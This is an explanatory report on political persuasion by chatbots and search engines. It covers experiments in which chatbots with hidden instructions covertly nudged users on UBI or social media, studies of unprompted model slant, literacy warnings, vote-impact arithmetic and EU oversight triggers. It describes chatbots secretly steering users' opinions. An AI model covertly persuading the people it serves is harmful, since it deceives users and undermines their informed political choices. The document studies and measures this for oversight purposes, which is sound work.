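A small average effect could mean that few people saw the arguments or that the arguments did little to those who saw them. Assignment raised the share who saw an argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation (0.36 SD), the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual effect was 0.034 SD, roughly a tenth of the effect in the open conversation. Limited exposure explains a factor of about two in that gap. The other factor of five comes from the weakness of the remarks and the time that had passed since people read them.

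Velez and colleagues also tested whether people were more persuaded if their conversations gave the chatbot more openings to raise UBI. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks through the chatbot with its hidden instructions and counted how often it raised UBI. The counts predicted later exposure well. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the effect on attitudes was no larger for people with more predicted openings, changing by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation increase in openings (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

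This result is consistent with the remarks being weak, but it is poor evidence that further remarks would have had no added effect. If 1.2 persuasive conversations produced a shift of 0.034 SD, each accounted for about 0.028 SD. The group with the most openings had about one more such conversation than the group with the fewest, so it should have moved only about 0.03 SD further. That is roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings, which is well inside the interval. The data are therefore compatible with the effects of repeated remarks adding up steadily or not at all.

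The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven models they tested, all from American companies. But the DeepSeek result is more relevant to the field experiment, because only 28% of participants used the Claude option at all during the eight weeks.

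The remarks probably failed because they were so short. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with 76,977 participants, filling a conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told just to be persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they delivered more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot limited to one or two sentences loses most of the advantage of delivering more information.

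### A slanted answer to the user's own question

Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that was slanted throughout a conversation in a side experiment. They randomly assigned 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. Among the 2,922 people who answered the survey that week, the slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD in favour of social media (0.095 to 0.240).

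Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for most of the next five weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable. Few experiments on nudges have followed people for so long. The shift came mainly from people's answers to two statements about harm. One was that scientists consider social media harmful. People became less likely to agree with it, and this difference was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks. They may have still remembered what the chatbot told them about the research even after their general opinion of social media had drifted back.

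Velez and colleagues use this result to show that hidden instructions can change attitudes when people do discuss the topic. However, the instructions were much stronger than those for UBI. The chatbot made a sustained case for social media, left out harms unless the user mentioned them, and steered web searches toward favourable evidence. The result is therefore better evidence about slanted answers to people who ask about a subject than about passing remarks. The effect is close to the 0.22 SD that Jakesch and colleagues found for a writing assistant that favoured social media, although their comparison group had no assistant. Velez and colleagues did not preregister the side experiment.

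### What users noticed

The hidden instructions made the chatbot seem slightly more biased and more intent on persuading, as the table shows. Treated participants were also less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying to steer its users would therefore risk losing some of them, especially if its chatbot raised politics more often or argued harder.

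The evidence for this commercial cost is modest. The team added these questions to its registered plan only days before the final survey, and the p-values were 0.049 after correction for multiple tests. Treated participants trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the team paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, which could have hidden a drop in voluntary use.

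Suspicion probably doesn't explain why the covert remarks had so little effect. The open conversation seemed far more biased to the people who had it, yet it changed their answers far more.

### How far the result extends

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Attitudes toward UBI should be easy to move, and voters would probably be harder to influence on abortion or a presidential election. The payments kept people talking to the chatbot, and the added economics prompts nearly doubled exposure.

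Other features of the UBI experiment may have made covert persuasion harder. The chatbot made only brief remarks, and participants had known it for just four weeks. They had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive material. The team gave the chatbot instructions but did not train it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that such training could make models up to 51% more persuasive in open conversations. The same boost would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD, but nobody has tested a model trained to make effective passing remarks. A company could also feed a chatbot biased sources, which the team did not try.

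Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than the average registered voter. The chatbot opposed each person's existing view, whereas a company with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction. Many of the company's users would already agree with it, so their views could shift less.

Effects on action may matter as well as effects on attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that open conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Fact-filled arguments worked best on attitudes but worst on signing, and the gains in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A covert reminder to act might therefore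 work differently from a covert argument, but Velez and colleagues did not test such a reminder. The researchers behind the petition experiments acknowledge that their reliance on participants who were paid to pay attention is a limitation.

Simon had already argued in September 2026, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than it looks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, went further and wrote that persuasion in studies does not translate into the real world. The UBI experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because passing remarks hardly moved participants but one open conversation moved similar participants a long way. A chatbot could therefore still influence people who choose to discuss an issue with it.

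### Models that nobody told to take a side

A model can also have a slant without any hidden instructions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether such a slant changes opinions. They scored 43 models on their answers to political questions, then used the scores to pick relatively liberal and relatively conservative models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes.

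Each of the 1,523 American participants considered one proposal on each of the four topics. For each topic, the software randomly assigned them to one of six conditions. In two, a model had instructions to argue the liberal or the conservative side. In two others, a liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning model had to stay on topic but otherwise behave naturally. The last two conditions were a balanced chatbot and no conversation. Conversations lasted three minutes, after which participants said whether they supported or opposed the proposal. Participants did not learn which kind of model they had talked to.

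| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Shift toward the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| All liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | 3.5 percentage points |
| Models behaving naturally | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 percentage points |
| Told to argue, compared with behaving naturally | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | 10.6 percentage points |

Aldahoul and colleagues found an overall shift of 3.5 points, which they note is larger than the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. This figure averages a large effect from models told to argue and no detectable effect from models behaving naturally, so it does not describe what happens when people talk to an ordinary chatbot. It also depends on the share of conversations in each condition. The team deliberately assigned extra conversations to the natural condition because its effect would be the hardest to detect.

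The null result for natural conversations is more informative than many because the team set its smallest effect of interest in advance, at an odds ratio of about 1.56 between the conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models. The whole interval lies below that. Judging by how the paper's other odds ratios convert to percentage points, 1.56 corresponds to a shift of about 4 points, and the interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.4 points. One natural conversation is therefore unlikely to move opinion by more than about 1.5 points toward the model's side. The shift could still be 0.7 points, the average effect of an advertisement on vote intention in Coppock and colleagues' experiments.

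The team stopped at about 1,500 participants instead of the planned maximum of 2,000 because continuing had almost no chance of finding an effect. This rule could not produce a false positive, since it allowed the team to stop only when the results looked unpromising.

The null result could mean that people resisted a slant or that the natural conversations had little slant. A model that picks a side on a forced-choice survey question may still explain both sides to a user. Most of the models also leaned left in the survey tests, so some of the "conservative" ones were only less liberal than the others. If this shared lean had influenced people, both groups would have moved to the left of participants who had a balanced conversation or no conversation, but neither group detectably did.

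An earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), did find an effect. Models that nobody had told to persuade still moved voters toward Joe Biden. Biden supporters and neutral voters moved further when a model's answers favoured him more strongly. The two studies used different models and questions, and a model's slant may show more in a conversation about a presidential candidate than in one about a specific tax proposal. Aldahoul and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about short conversations on four policy topics, but it does not show that every unprompted slant is harmless.

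### Perceived bias as a brake

Chatbots told to argue a position are persuasive enough that researchers have looked for simple protections. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences. It told people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their mind about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

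The warning reduced the change in people's answers by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, telling some participants exactly which view the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning.

The 48% is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points on a 100-point scale, the warning reduced movement by 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points. That makes the reduction only about a quarter, though the two averages weight the experiments differently. The movement without a warning is also hard to interpret, because the chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answer, and some would have given a less extreme answer the second time anyway. The warning's effect in points does not have this problem, since the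 researchers randomly assigned who saw one.

People also resist more when they believe a chatbot favours the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with a chatbot an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

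The stronger message cut the average change in belief by 28% (16% to 40%), and the lighter one by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued back. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The chatbot in this experiment was trying to correct mistakes, so the suspicion that protects people from manipulation can also make them less open to accurate information.

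People who notice a chatbot's bias on their own may still be swayed by it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a chatbot that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. Participants moved toward the biased chatbot's side on several tasks. For example, Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of an imaginary city budget by 5.7 percentage points. People who recognised the bias moved about as much as those who did not. Participants who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but the researchers did not randomise knowledge of AI or awareness of the bias, so neither comparison shows cause and effect.

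Fisher and colleagues' result resembles the search experiments, in which people who noticed a slanted ranking were no less affected by it. A warning before the conversation may work better because it gives people a reason to question each argument. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people before they used a slanted writing assistant and found that the warning did not reduce its influence. In an open conversation, a user can see that the chatbot is arguing and can argue back, whereas someone finishing a sentence has little reason to dispute the suggestion.

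A chatbot's passing remark about UBI resembles the sentence completion more than the debate. Researchers have not yet tested whether a literacy warning would weaken the effect of such remarks over weeks of ordinary use. The covert effect is only 0.034 SD, so even if a warning halved it, the reduction would be very hard to detect. A reduction of 0.017 SD is about one standard error at the precision Velez and colleagues achieved.

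## From an effect per person to an effect on a population

A shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would never show in one person, but across millions of users it could still change a close result. A simple model of the number of votes moved multiplies seven quantities:

V = N × u × e × s × d × r × c

Here V is the favoured side's net gain in votes, N is the number of voters, u is the share of voters who use the system, and e is the share of those users who encounter the slanted material before the vote. The effect on an exposed person in an experiment is d, and s is the slant of the real material as a fraction of the slant in that experiment. The share of the effect that remains on election day is r, and c is the share that other sources do not cancel. In a two-sided vote, the margin changes by 2V.

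The value of d must be the effect on people who were exposed. In the invented tram experiment, the assignment effect was 3 percentage points, 60% of the nudge group opened a slanted summary, and the effect on those people was 5 points. For a million users, the gain is 1,000,000 × 3% = 30,000 votes, or 600,000 × 5% = 30,000. Multiplying the 600,000 exposed people by the assignment effect gives 18,000, which is wrong because the 3 points are already an average that includes the 40% who saw nothing. The assignment effect can be applied to all users only if people outside the experiment see the material as often as participants did. If only 20% of real users opened a summary, the gain would be 200,000 × 5% = 10,000 votes.

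The same mistake is possible with r and c. The result of a trial that lasts for weeks in ordinary use already reflects some fading and some competing information, so discounting it again for both would understate the effect. Most laboratory estimates need both discounts because they come from answers given minutes after exposure.

### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

About half of American adults use chatbots, but far fewer use them to follow an election. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, 8% of adults, or 15% of chatbot users, said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that 40% of those using chatbots for midterm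 information wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, or about 3% of all adults. The 40% has a margin of error of 5.7 points because only 427 respondents were in the group.

Company records give much lower figures because they count conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is rough, since 0.01% of the whole sample is only 25 conversations.

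The survey and the records differ less than they seem to, partly because the survey counts users and the records count conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 asks for voting advice, someone who has 100 conversations during a campaign has about a 1% chance of asking at least once. Pew's figures imply a higher share, about 6% of chatbot users, but its question was about suggestions on how to choose, which is broader than voting advice, and the survey covered every chatbot.

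Use also rises sharply as the vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, the latter about ten times the share in the October sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters in these contests also have little else to base a choice on, so d and c may both be higher there. Kalla and Broockman's estimates for campaign contact follow the same pattern, with an effect of 3.2 points in ballot measures and almost none in general elections.

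A recommendation can also depend on what the user asks for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options in a mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. A conservative with the opposite aim might have received the opposite advice. Advice that follows each user's goals can influence many votes with little net effect, so the number of people who receive advice does not indicate V unless the advice consistently favours one side.

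### Audits before elections

An audit runs fixed queries on a system and records what it shows. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues sent automated browsers to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo shortly before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections. The browsers ran from five European countries and 15 American counties. They entered neutral queries such as "European elections 2024" and collected about 4,360 first pages of results. The team also gathered 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, then counted the politicians, parties and issues that appeared.

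In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than any other political family. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo mentioned it more often than all other families combined. In the United States, the two parties appeared about equally often, with a small but consistent tilt toward Republicans. Queries about issues produced a larger difference. On Google, 83% of the results that named an issue named one that mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which concerns nearly everyone, the figure was 62%.

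These percentages measure visibility, not support. The team counted names in headlines and web addresses, so an article warning against a radical-right party counted as much as one praising it. Most of these mentions were on news pages. Visibility may still help a party, and Damião and colleagues cite research that links it to votes, particularly for the radical right. But there is no valid way to convert "83% of issue results" into a value of s, because the ranking experiments used pages that argued for one candidate. To estimate s, researchers would have to show the audited pages to randomly chosen voters and measure the effect.

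Chance is another problem for audits. In *The Matter of Chance* (2021), Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa ran 200 identical simulated users on six search engines a week before the Super Tuesday primaries of 2020. The simulated users searched at the same moment, from the same location and with no browsing history, yet those on the same engine often received different results. Researchers who run each query only once can therefore mistake a random difference for a slant. Random differences also affect a population less than an individual, because they push some users one way and some the other.

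The slant of search results can also differ between queries. Urman and colleagues describe an earlier audit of the 2016 primaries in which Google's results for "Donald Trump" leaned slightly conservative and those for "Hillary Clinton" slightly liberal. If supporters mostly look up their own candidate, these results would reinforce existing views without shifting the population's overall opinion much.

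### What counts as neutral

An audit can only find a slant relative to some baseline, and reasonable baselines can give different results. Suppose a party won 10% of the vote at the last election, now stands at 20% in the polls, and features in 30% of political news. A search engine gives it 25% of all mentions. That share is too high if the baseline is the last election or the polls, but too low if the baseline is the news. It is also too high if ten parties are running and each deserves equal space, since each would then get 10%.

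Each of these standards favours some parties over others. Past election results favour established parties, polls favour rising ones, and news coverage reflects editors' choices. Equal space gives a tiny party as much attention as the governing party. An older method uses the average across several search engines, but that cannot detect a slant they all share. Damião and colleagues compared Google and ChatGPT with past election results, polls and news coverage, and found that search results mentioned the European far right more than any of the three would predict. A finding that holds against several baselines is much stronger than one that depends on a single baseline, though critics could still object to all three.

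Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" because neutrality has no agreed definition. Instead, they compared models with people. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and to answer 46 questions from a national survey of voters. They then used a standard political science method to place the models on the same scale as the legislators, judges and voters, with those who tend to vote alike close together.

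Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different topics offset each other. A model could answer to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Its average position is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a referendum about a single question. The prompts told the models to act as a voter, legislator or judge, but the conclusions were broadly similar without the role.

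### An electorate of 10 million

Suppose 10 million people vote in a national referendum and a popular chatbot tends to favour one side. The table gives low, middle and high assumptions for each part of the calculation.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the chatbot (u) | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Users who discuss the referendum with it (e) | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Effect of a fully one-sided conversation (d) | 2.5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
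| Slant compared with such a conversation (s) | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Effect left on election day (r) | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Effect not cancelled by other sources (c) | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| **Net votes gained (V)** | **30** | **1,620** | **87,480** |

Evidence supports some of these inputs. The middle value for e is Pew's share of chatbot users who sought election information. The high value for d is close to a result from Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, in which models told to argue outperformed models behaving naturally by 10.6 points. The middle value for r comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that 36% to 42% of an open conversation's effect remained after a month. The values for s and c are little more than guesses.

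In the middle case, 3 million people use the chatbot and 450,000 discuss the referendum with it. A fully one-sided conversation would win over 22,500 of them. That number falls to 6,750 because the slant is milder, to 2,700 after the effect fades, and to 1,620 after accounting for competing sources. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin changes by 3,240 votes, or 0.03 percentage points. In the high case it changes by 1.7 points, enough to reverse many close referendums.

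The range from 30 to 87,480 exaggerates the uncertainty, because it requires all six guesses to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated. The high values are 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1.5 times the middle ones. Errors in a product combine on a logarithmic scale, so the calculation takes the logarithm of each factor, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root:

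√(2 × (ln 1.5)² + 3 × (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.73

This is a factor of e^1.73, or about 5.6, in either direction, so the 90% range for V is about 290 to 9,100 votes. If the errors are related, the range is wider. For example, a referendum on an unfamiliar question might lead more people to consult the chatbot and also make them easier to persuade.

Slant contributes about 40% of the combined squared uncertainty, more than any other input. If an audit narrowed the uncertainty in slant from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the overall uncertainty would fall from a factor of 5.6 to a factor of 4.0.

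The table also assumes that the effect exists and has a known direction, which is uncertain for chatbots that aren't instructed to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues' interval for natural conversations ran from about −1.7 to 1.4 points toward the model's side. This estimate measures s and d together, so the calculation needs no separate value for slant. With the middle values for everything else, the result for the model's side ranges from a loss of 1,800 votes to a gain of 1,500.

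A company that deliberately instructed its chatbot might shift more votes. In Velez and colleagues' trial, covert remarks had an assignment effect of 1 percentage point on a hypothetical vote (−1.6 to 3.7). Among 3 million users, that would mean 30,000 votes gained, but the interval runs from 48,000 lost to 111,000 gained, so the trial can't rule out either a decisive effect or no effect.

### Claims that Google shifted millions of votes

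Robert Epstein has made the most prominent claims about actual elections. In December 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that Google alone had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024. In Texas in 2024, he said that Google had "flipped" hundreds of elections, including the 2020 presidential election.

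| Election | Votes, according to Epstein | Monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.6 to 10.4 million shifted | 95 people, 21 of them undecided, over 25 days |
| 2020 | At least 6 million shifted | 733 people in three states, over 400,000 saved items |
| 2024 (forecast) | 6.4 to 25.5 million at risk | Over 13,000 people in 50 states by December 2023, over 66 million saved items |

The 6 million figure comes from a television interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Strongly biased in favor of liberals’*. The description of the 2020 panel is in a letter to Google published by the Office of Senator Ted Cruz (2020).

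For the 2016 election, Epstein's team recorded the search results that its recruits saw and paid online raters to judge whether each page favoured a candidate. Reason's *Does Google Secretly Manipulate Us To Vote for Democrats?* reports that Google's results leaned toward Clinton in all ten positions on the first page, while Bing's and Yahoo's did not. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Google returned twice as many pro-Clinton articles as Yahoo.

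A gap between two search engines does not show which of them, if either, was neutral. Google's results could have reflected the news available that autumn while Yahoo's did not. *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019) quotes Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School, who objected that the researchers never defined a biased result and instead left the raters to decide what counted as one.

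The team also discarded the results of people with Gmail accounts after finding them less biased, reasoning that Google might have identified these recruits and sent them balanced pages. Singel called this "equally laughable and sad". The theory is possible, but removing data because they show less bias makes the rest look more biased even if the theory is false.

The step from slanted pages to votes is the weakest. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that the paper did not give enough information to tell how Epstein had reached his estimate. The assumptions in Epstein's paper on search suggestions imply that 17 to 22 million undecided voters used search engines for political information in 2016. Under the population model, Google would have had to win over a net 12% to 16% of these voters, and keep them persuaded until they voted, to shift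 2.6 million votes.

The net gain of 18.6% in the American online experiment would be enough to produce the 2.6 million votes, but those participants hardly knew the candidates. In the Indian experiment, where voters did know them, the net gain was 3.6%. Applied to the same 17 to 22 million people, that gives 0.6 to 0.8 million votes, assuming that Google's real results were as slanted as the mock ones, the effect never faded and nothing else influenced these voters. With the middle values for s, r and c from the referendum example, the total falls to between 43,000 and 58,000. This shows how much of the 2.6 million depends on leaving out the three discounts, but it is not an estimate of what happened in 2016, since the values are guesses and nobody has established that Google had a slant. If Epstein's figure means a change in the margin instead of votes switched, the required share of switchers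 halves to between 6% and 8%, still well above the Indian result.

Aaron Brown, a statistician who examined the work for Reason, objected to the vote totals but not to the design of the experiments. He said the totals would be right only if the measured effects were the sole influence on voters, and that people whose minds change after five minutes of searching are probably also the least likely to vote. Epstein replied that stated intentions predict votes very well and that Brown underestimated influence that people cannot see. Epstein's first point is reasonable for intentions that people hold on the eve of an election, but the experiments measured intentions that had just changed.

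Google has consistently denied the accusation. A spokesperson told Kruzel that the company had never re-ranked or altered results to manipulate political sentiment. Epstein has been inconsistent about intent. Salon (2019) reported that he told CNN that year, "I don't have any evidence that Google manipulated anything", and said he had only evidence of bias. He also rejected Donald Trump's claim that Google had manipulated up to 16 million votes. By 2023 he was telling senators that Google had used "subliminal techniques" to shift votes in 2016 and had set out to guarantee Trump's defeat in 2020.

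His later panels are far larger, which reduces sampling error and makes personalised results easier to study. But saving more pages cannot show what a neutral page would look like or how many readers changed their vote.

### Why a tenth of a point is so hard to see

Critics of these claims cannot easily prove that the true effect is zero. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d gives about

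n = 7.85 × 0.5 / d²

people in each group. The 7.85 reflects the chosen power and threshold, and the 0.5 is the combined variance of two yes-or-no answers.

| True difference | People needed per group | Votes if it applied to all 10 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 | 500,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,200 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 157,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 3.9 million | 10,000 |

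Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people. In the middle case of the referendum, 1,620 votes spread over 3 million users is 0.054 percentage points per user. Detecting that would take 13.5 million people per group, more than the whole electorate. Even at the top of the 90% range, 9,100 votes, the experiment would need about 430,000 people per group, and realistically only the company could provide that many.

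Asking people about their views beforehand can reduce these numbers. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original, so a one-point effect needs about 7,400 people per group instead of 39,200. The reduction is smallest for undecided voters, whose earlier answers predict little about their later ones and who may be the easiest to influence.

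### What companies and accidents can add

A platform can reach the necessary scale because it can randomise millions of users at almost no cost. On the day of the 2010 American midterms, an experiment on 61 million Facebook users tested messages encouraging people to vote. Reason reports that about 340,000 more people voted as a result, and that the most effective message raised actual voting by 0.4%. Epstein cites the experiment as proof that platforms can change real behaviour. Brown replies that such a small effect makes Epstein's larger estimates implausible. Both have a point, but persuading someone to vote differs from changing whom they vote for. A platform studying vote choice would also have to rely on surveys instead of public records.

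Some of the randomisation already happens. Identical users in Urman and colleagues' study saw different results by chance, and real users presumably do too. Without creating a biased ranking, a search company could use its logs to compare people who typed the same query but happened to receive more or less favourable pages. But these chance differences may be far milder than a deliberate slant, which would make their effect even harder to detect.

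When a company launches a feature in some regions before others, researchers can compare how opinion changes in the two groups. Suppose AI summaries reach half of a country's districts before a referendum. Support rises from 50% to 52% in those districts and from 50% to 51.5% in the rest, so the estimated effect is half a percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that support would have changed equally in both groups without the summaries. That assumption is doubtful if the company launches first in big cities.

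Elections provide a similar comparison. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released, compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. In the May states, the share of conversations mainly about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in the other states. Only two of 210 topics rose more than politics in the May states relative to the rest, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that an election increases exposure, but it does not show whether the conversations changed anyone's vote. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

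An advantage of staggered launches over experiments on individuals is that whole regions change at once, so the comparison includes what users pass on to their friends. But the effective sample is closer to the number of regions than to the number of people. If a district's vote share typically varies by 3 points for unrelated reasons, comparing 100 districts with 100 others can reliably detect an effect of about 1.2 points. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 14,000 districts in each group.

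A change over time with no comparison group is much weaker evidence. Epstein told the Senate subcommittee that Google turned off its political bias on the day that three senators sent a letter to its chief executive. The letter, from the Office of Senator Ted Cruz, is dated 5 November 2020, two days after the election, when news coverage and reminders to vote would have changed anyway. Tracking other search engines over the same days would have helped separate Google's response to the letter from changes caused by the end of the campaign.

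The order of names on a ballot is a small nudge that affects real votes. Where officials rotate the order or draw it by lot, they create a natural experiment, and researchers can compare the same candidate's results in different positions. Brown estimates that being listed first gives a candidate 1% to 10% more votes. That is a large effect compared with campaign persuasion, but nearly every voter sees the ballot, and they see it while choosing, when the effect has no time to fade and no other source can counter it.

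## What measurements should trigger oversight

A slanted AI system could decide a close referendum with an effect too small for outsiders to detect. Regulators may therefore never find proof in the vote totals, and they will often be wrong if they act on suspicion alone. An oversight rule needs a trigger, a measurement that starts an investigation or imposes a duty once it passes a set level. The laws and company policies in place in December 2026 mostly base their triggers on the number of users, what a model can do, or serious harm to individuals. None of them sets a level of measured influence on opinion.

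### What triggers duties today

| Rule | Trigger | Would it catch a small nudge that adds up across a population? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Intended purpose of influencing votes | Only if the provider intends it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Very capable model, then an assessment of manipulation risk | In principle, but it sets no effect size |
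| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The company must look for it, but chooses how |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability to change beliefs substantially | Unlikely |
| OpenAI's framework | No persuasion threshold after April 2025 | No |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which a system must meet to be banned. Someone must have put the system on the market or used it, and it must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even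 if nobody intended the distortion.

A hidden slant could meet the condition on techniques, because the Commission treats influence as subliminal if people remain unaware of it, including influence on how they form opinions. But the Commission does not count "a minor influence" or lawful persuasion as material distortion. The harms it lists are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. A changed vote is not obviously any of these, although the Commission accepts that wider harm to society can add to them.

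When judging whether harm is significant, the Commission counts cumulative effects and the number of people affected, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. The effect of being assigned to the covert chatbot, 0.034 SD, would almost certainly fail that test however many people it reached. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that automated profiling for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. The high bar is partly deliberate, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

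An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 left this ban unchanged. According to the legal summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law added two bans on sexual imagery and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, so a general chatbot with an accidental slant would not qualify. The amendment also allowed the EU's AI Office to request information from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and impose fines. These powers could support the kind of testing described below.

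Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. For the most powerful models, the code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its description covers the strategic distortion of beliefs in large populations, including by influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This description fits small hidden nudges better than the ban does, but the word "strategic" fits a deliberate campaign better than an accidental shift in beliefs. Developers also decide how much risk to accept.

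The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, imposes stricter rules on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission designates them. ChatGPT became the first chatbot to be designated on 31 August 2026, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Its search function had averaged about 159 million monthly users. Hajdari reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, with a deadline at the end of November, but four months from the designation is the end of December. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* correctly gives January 2027, so the stricter duties have not yet begun.

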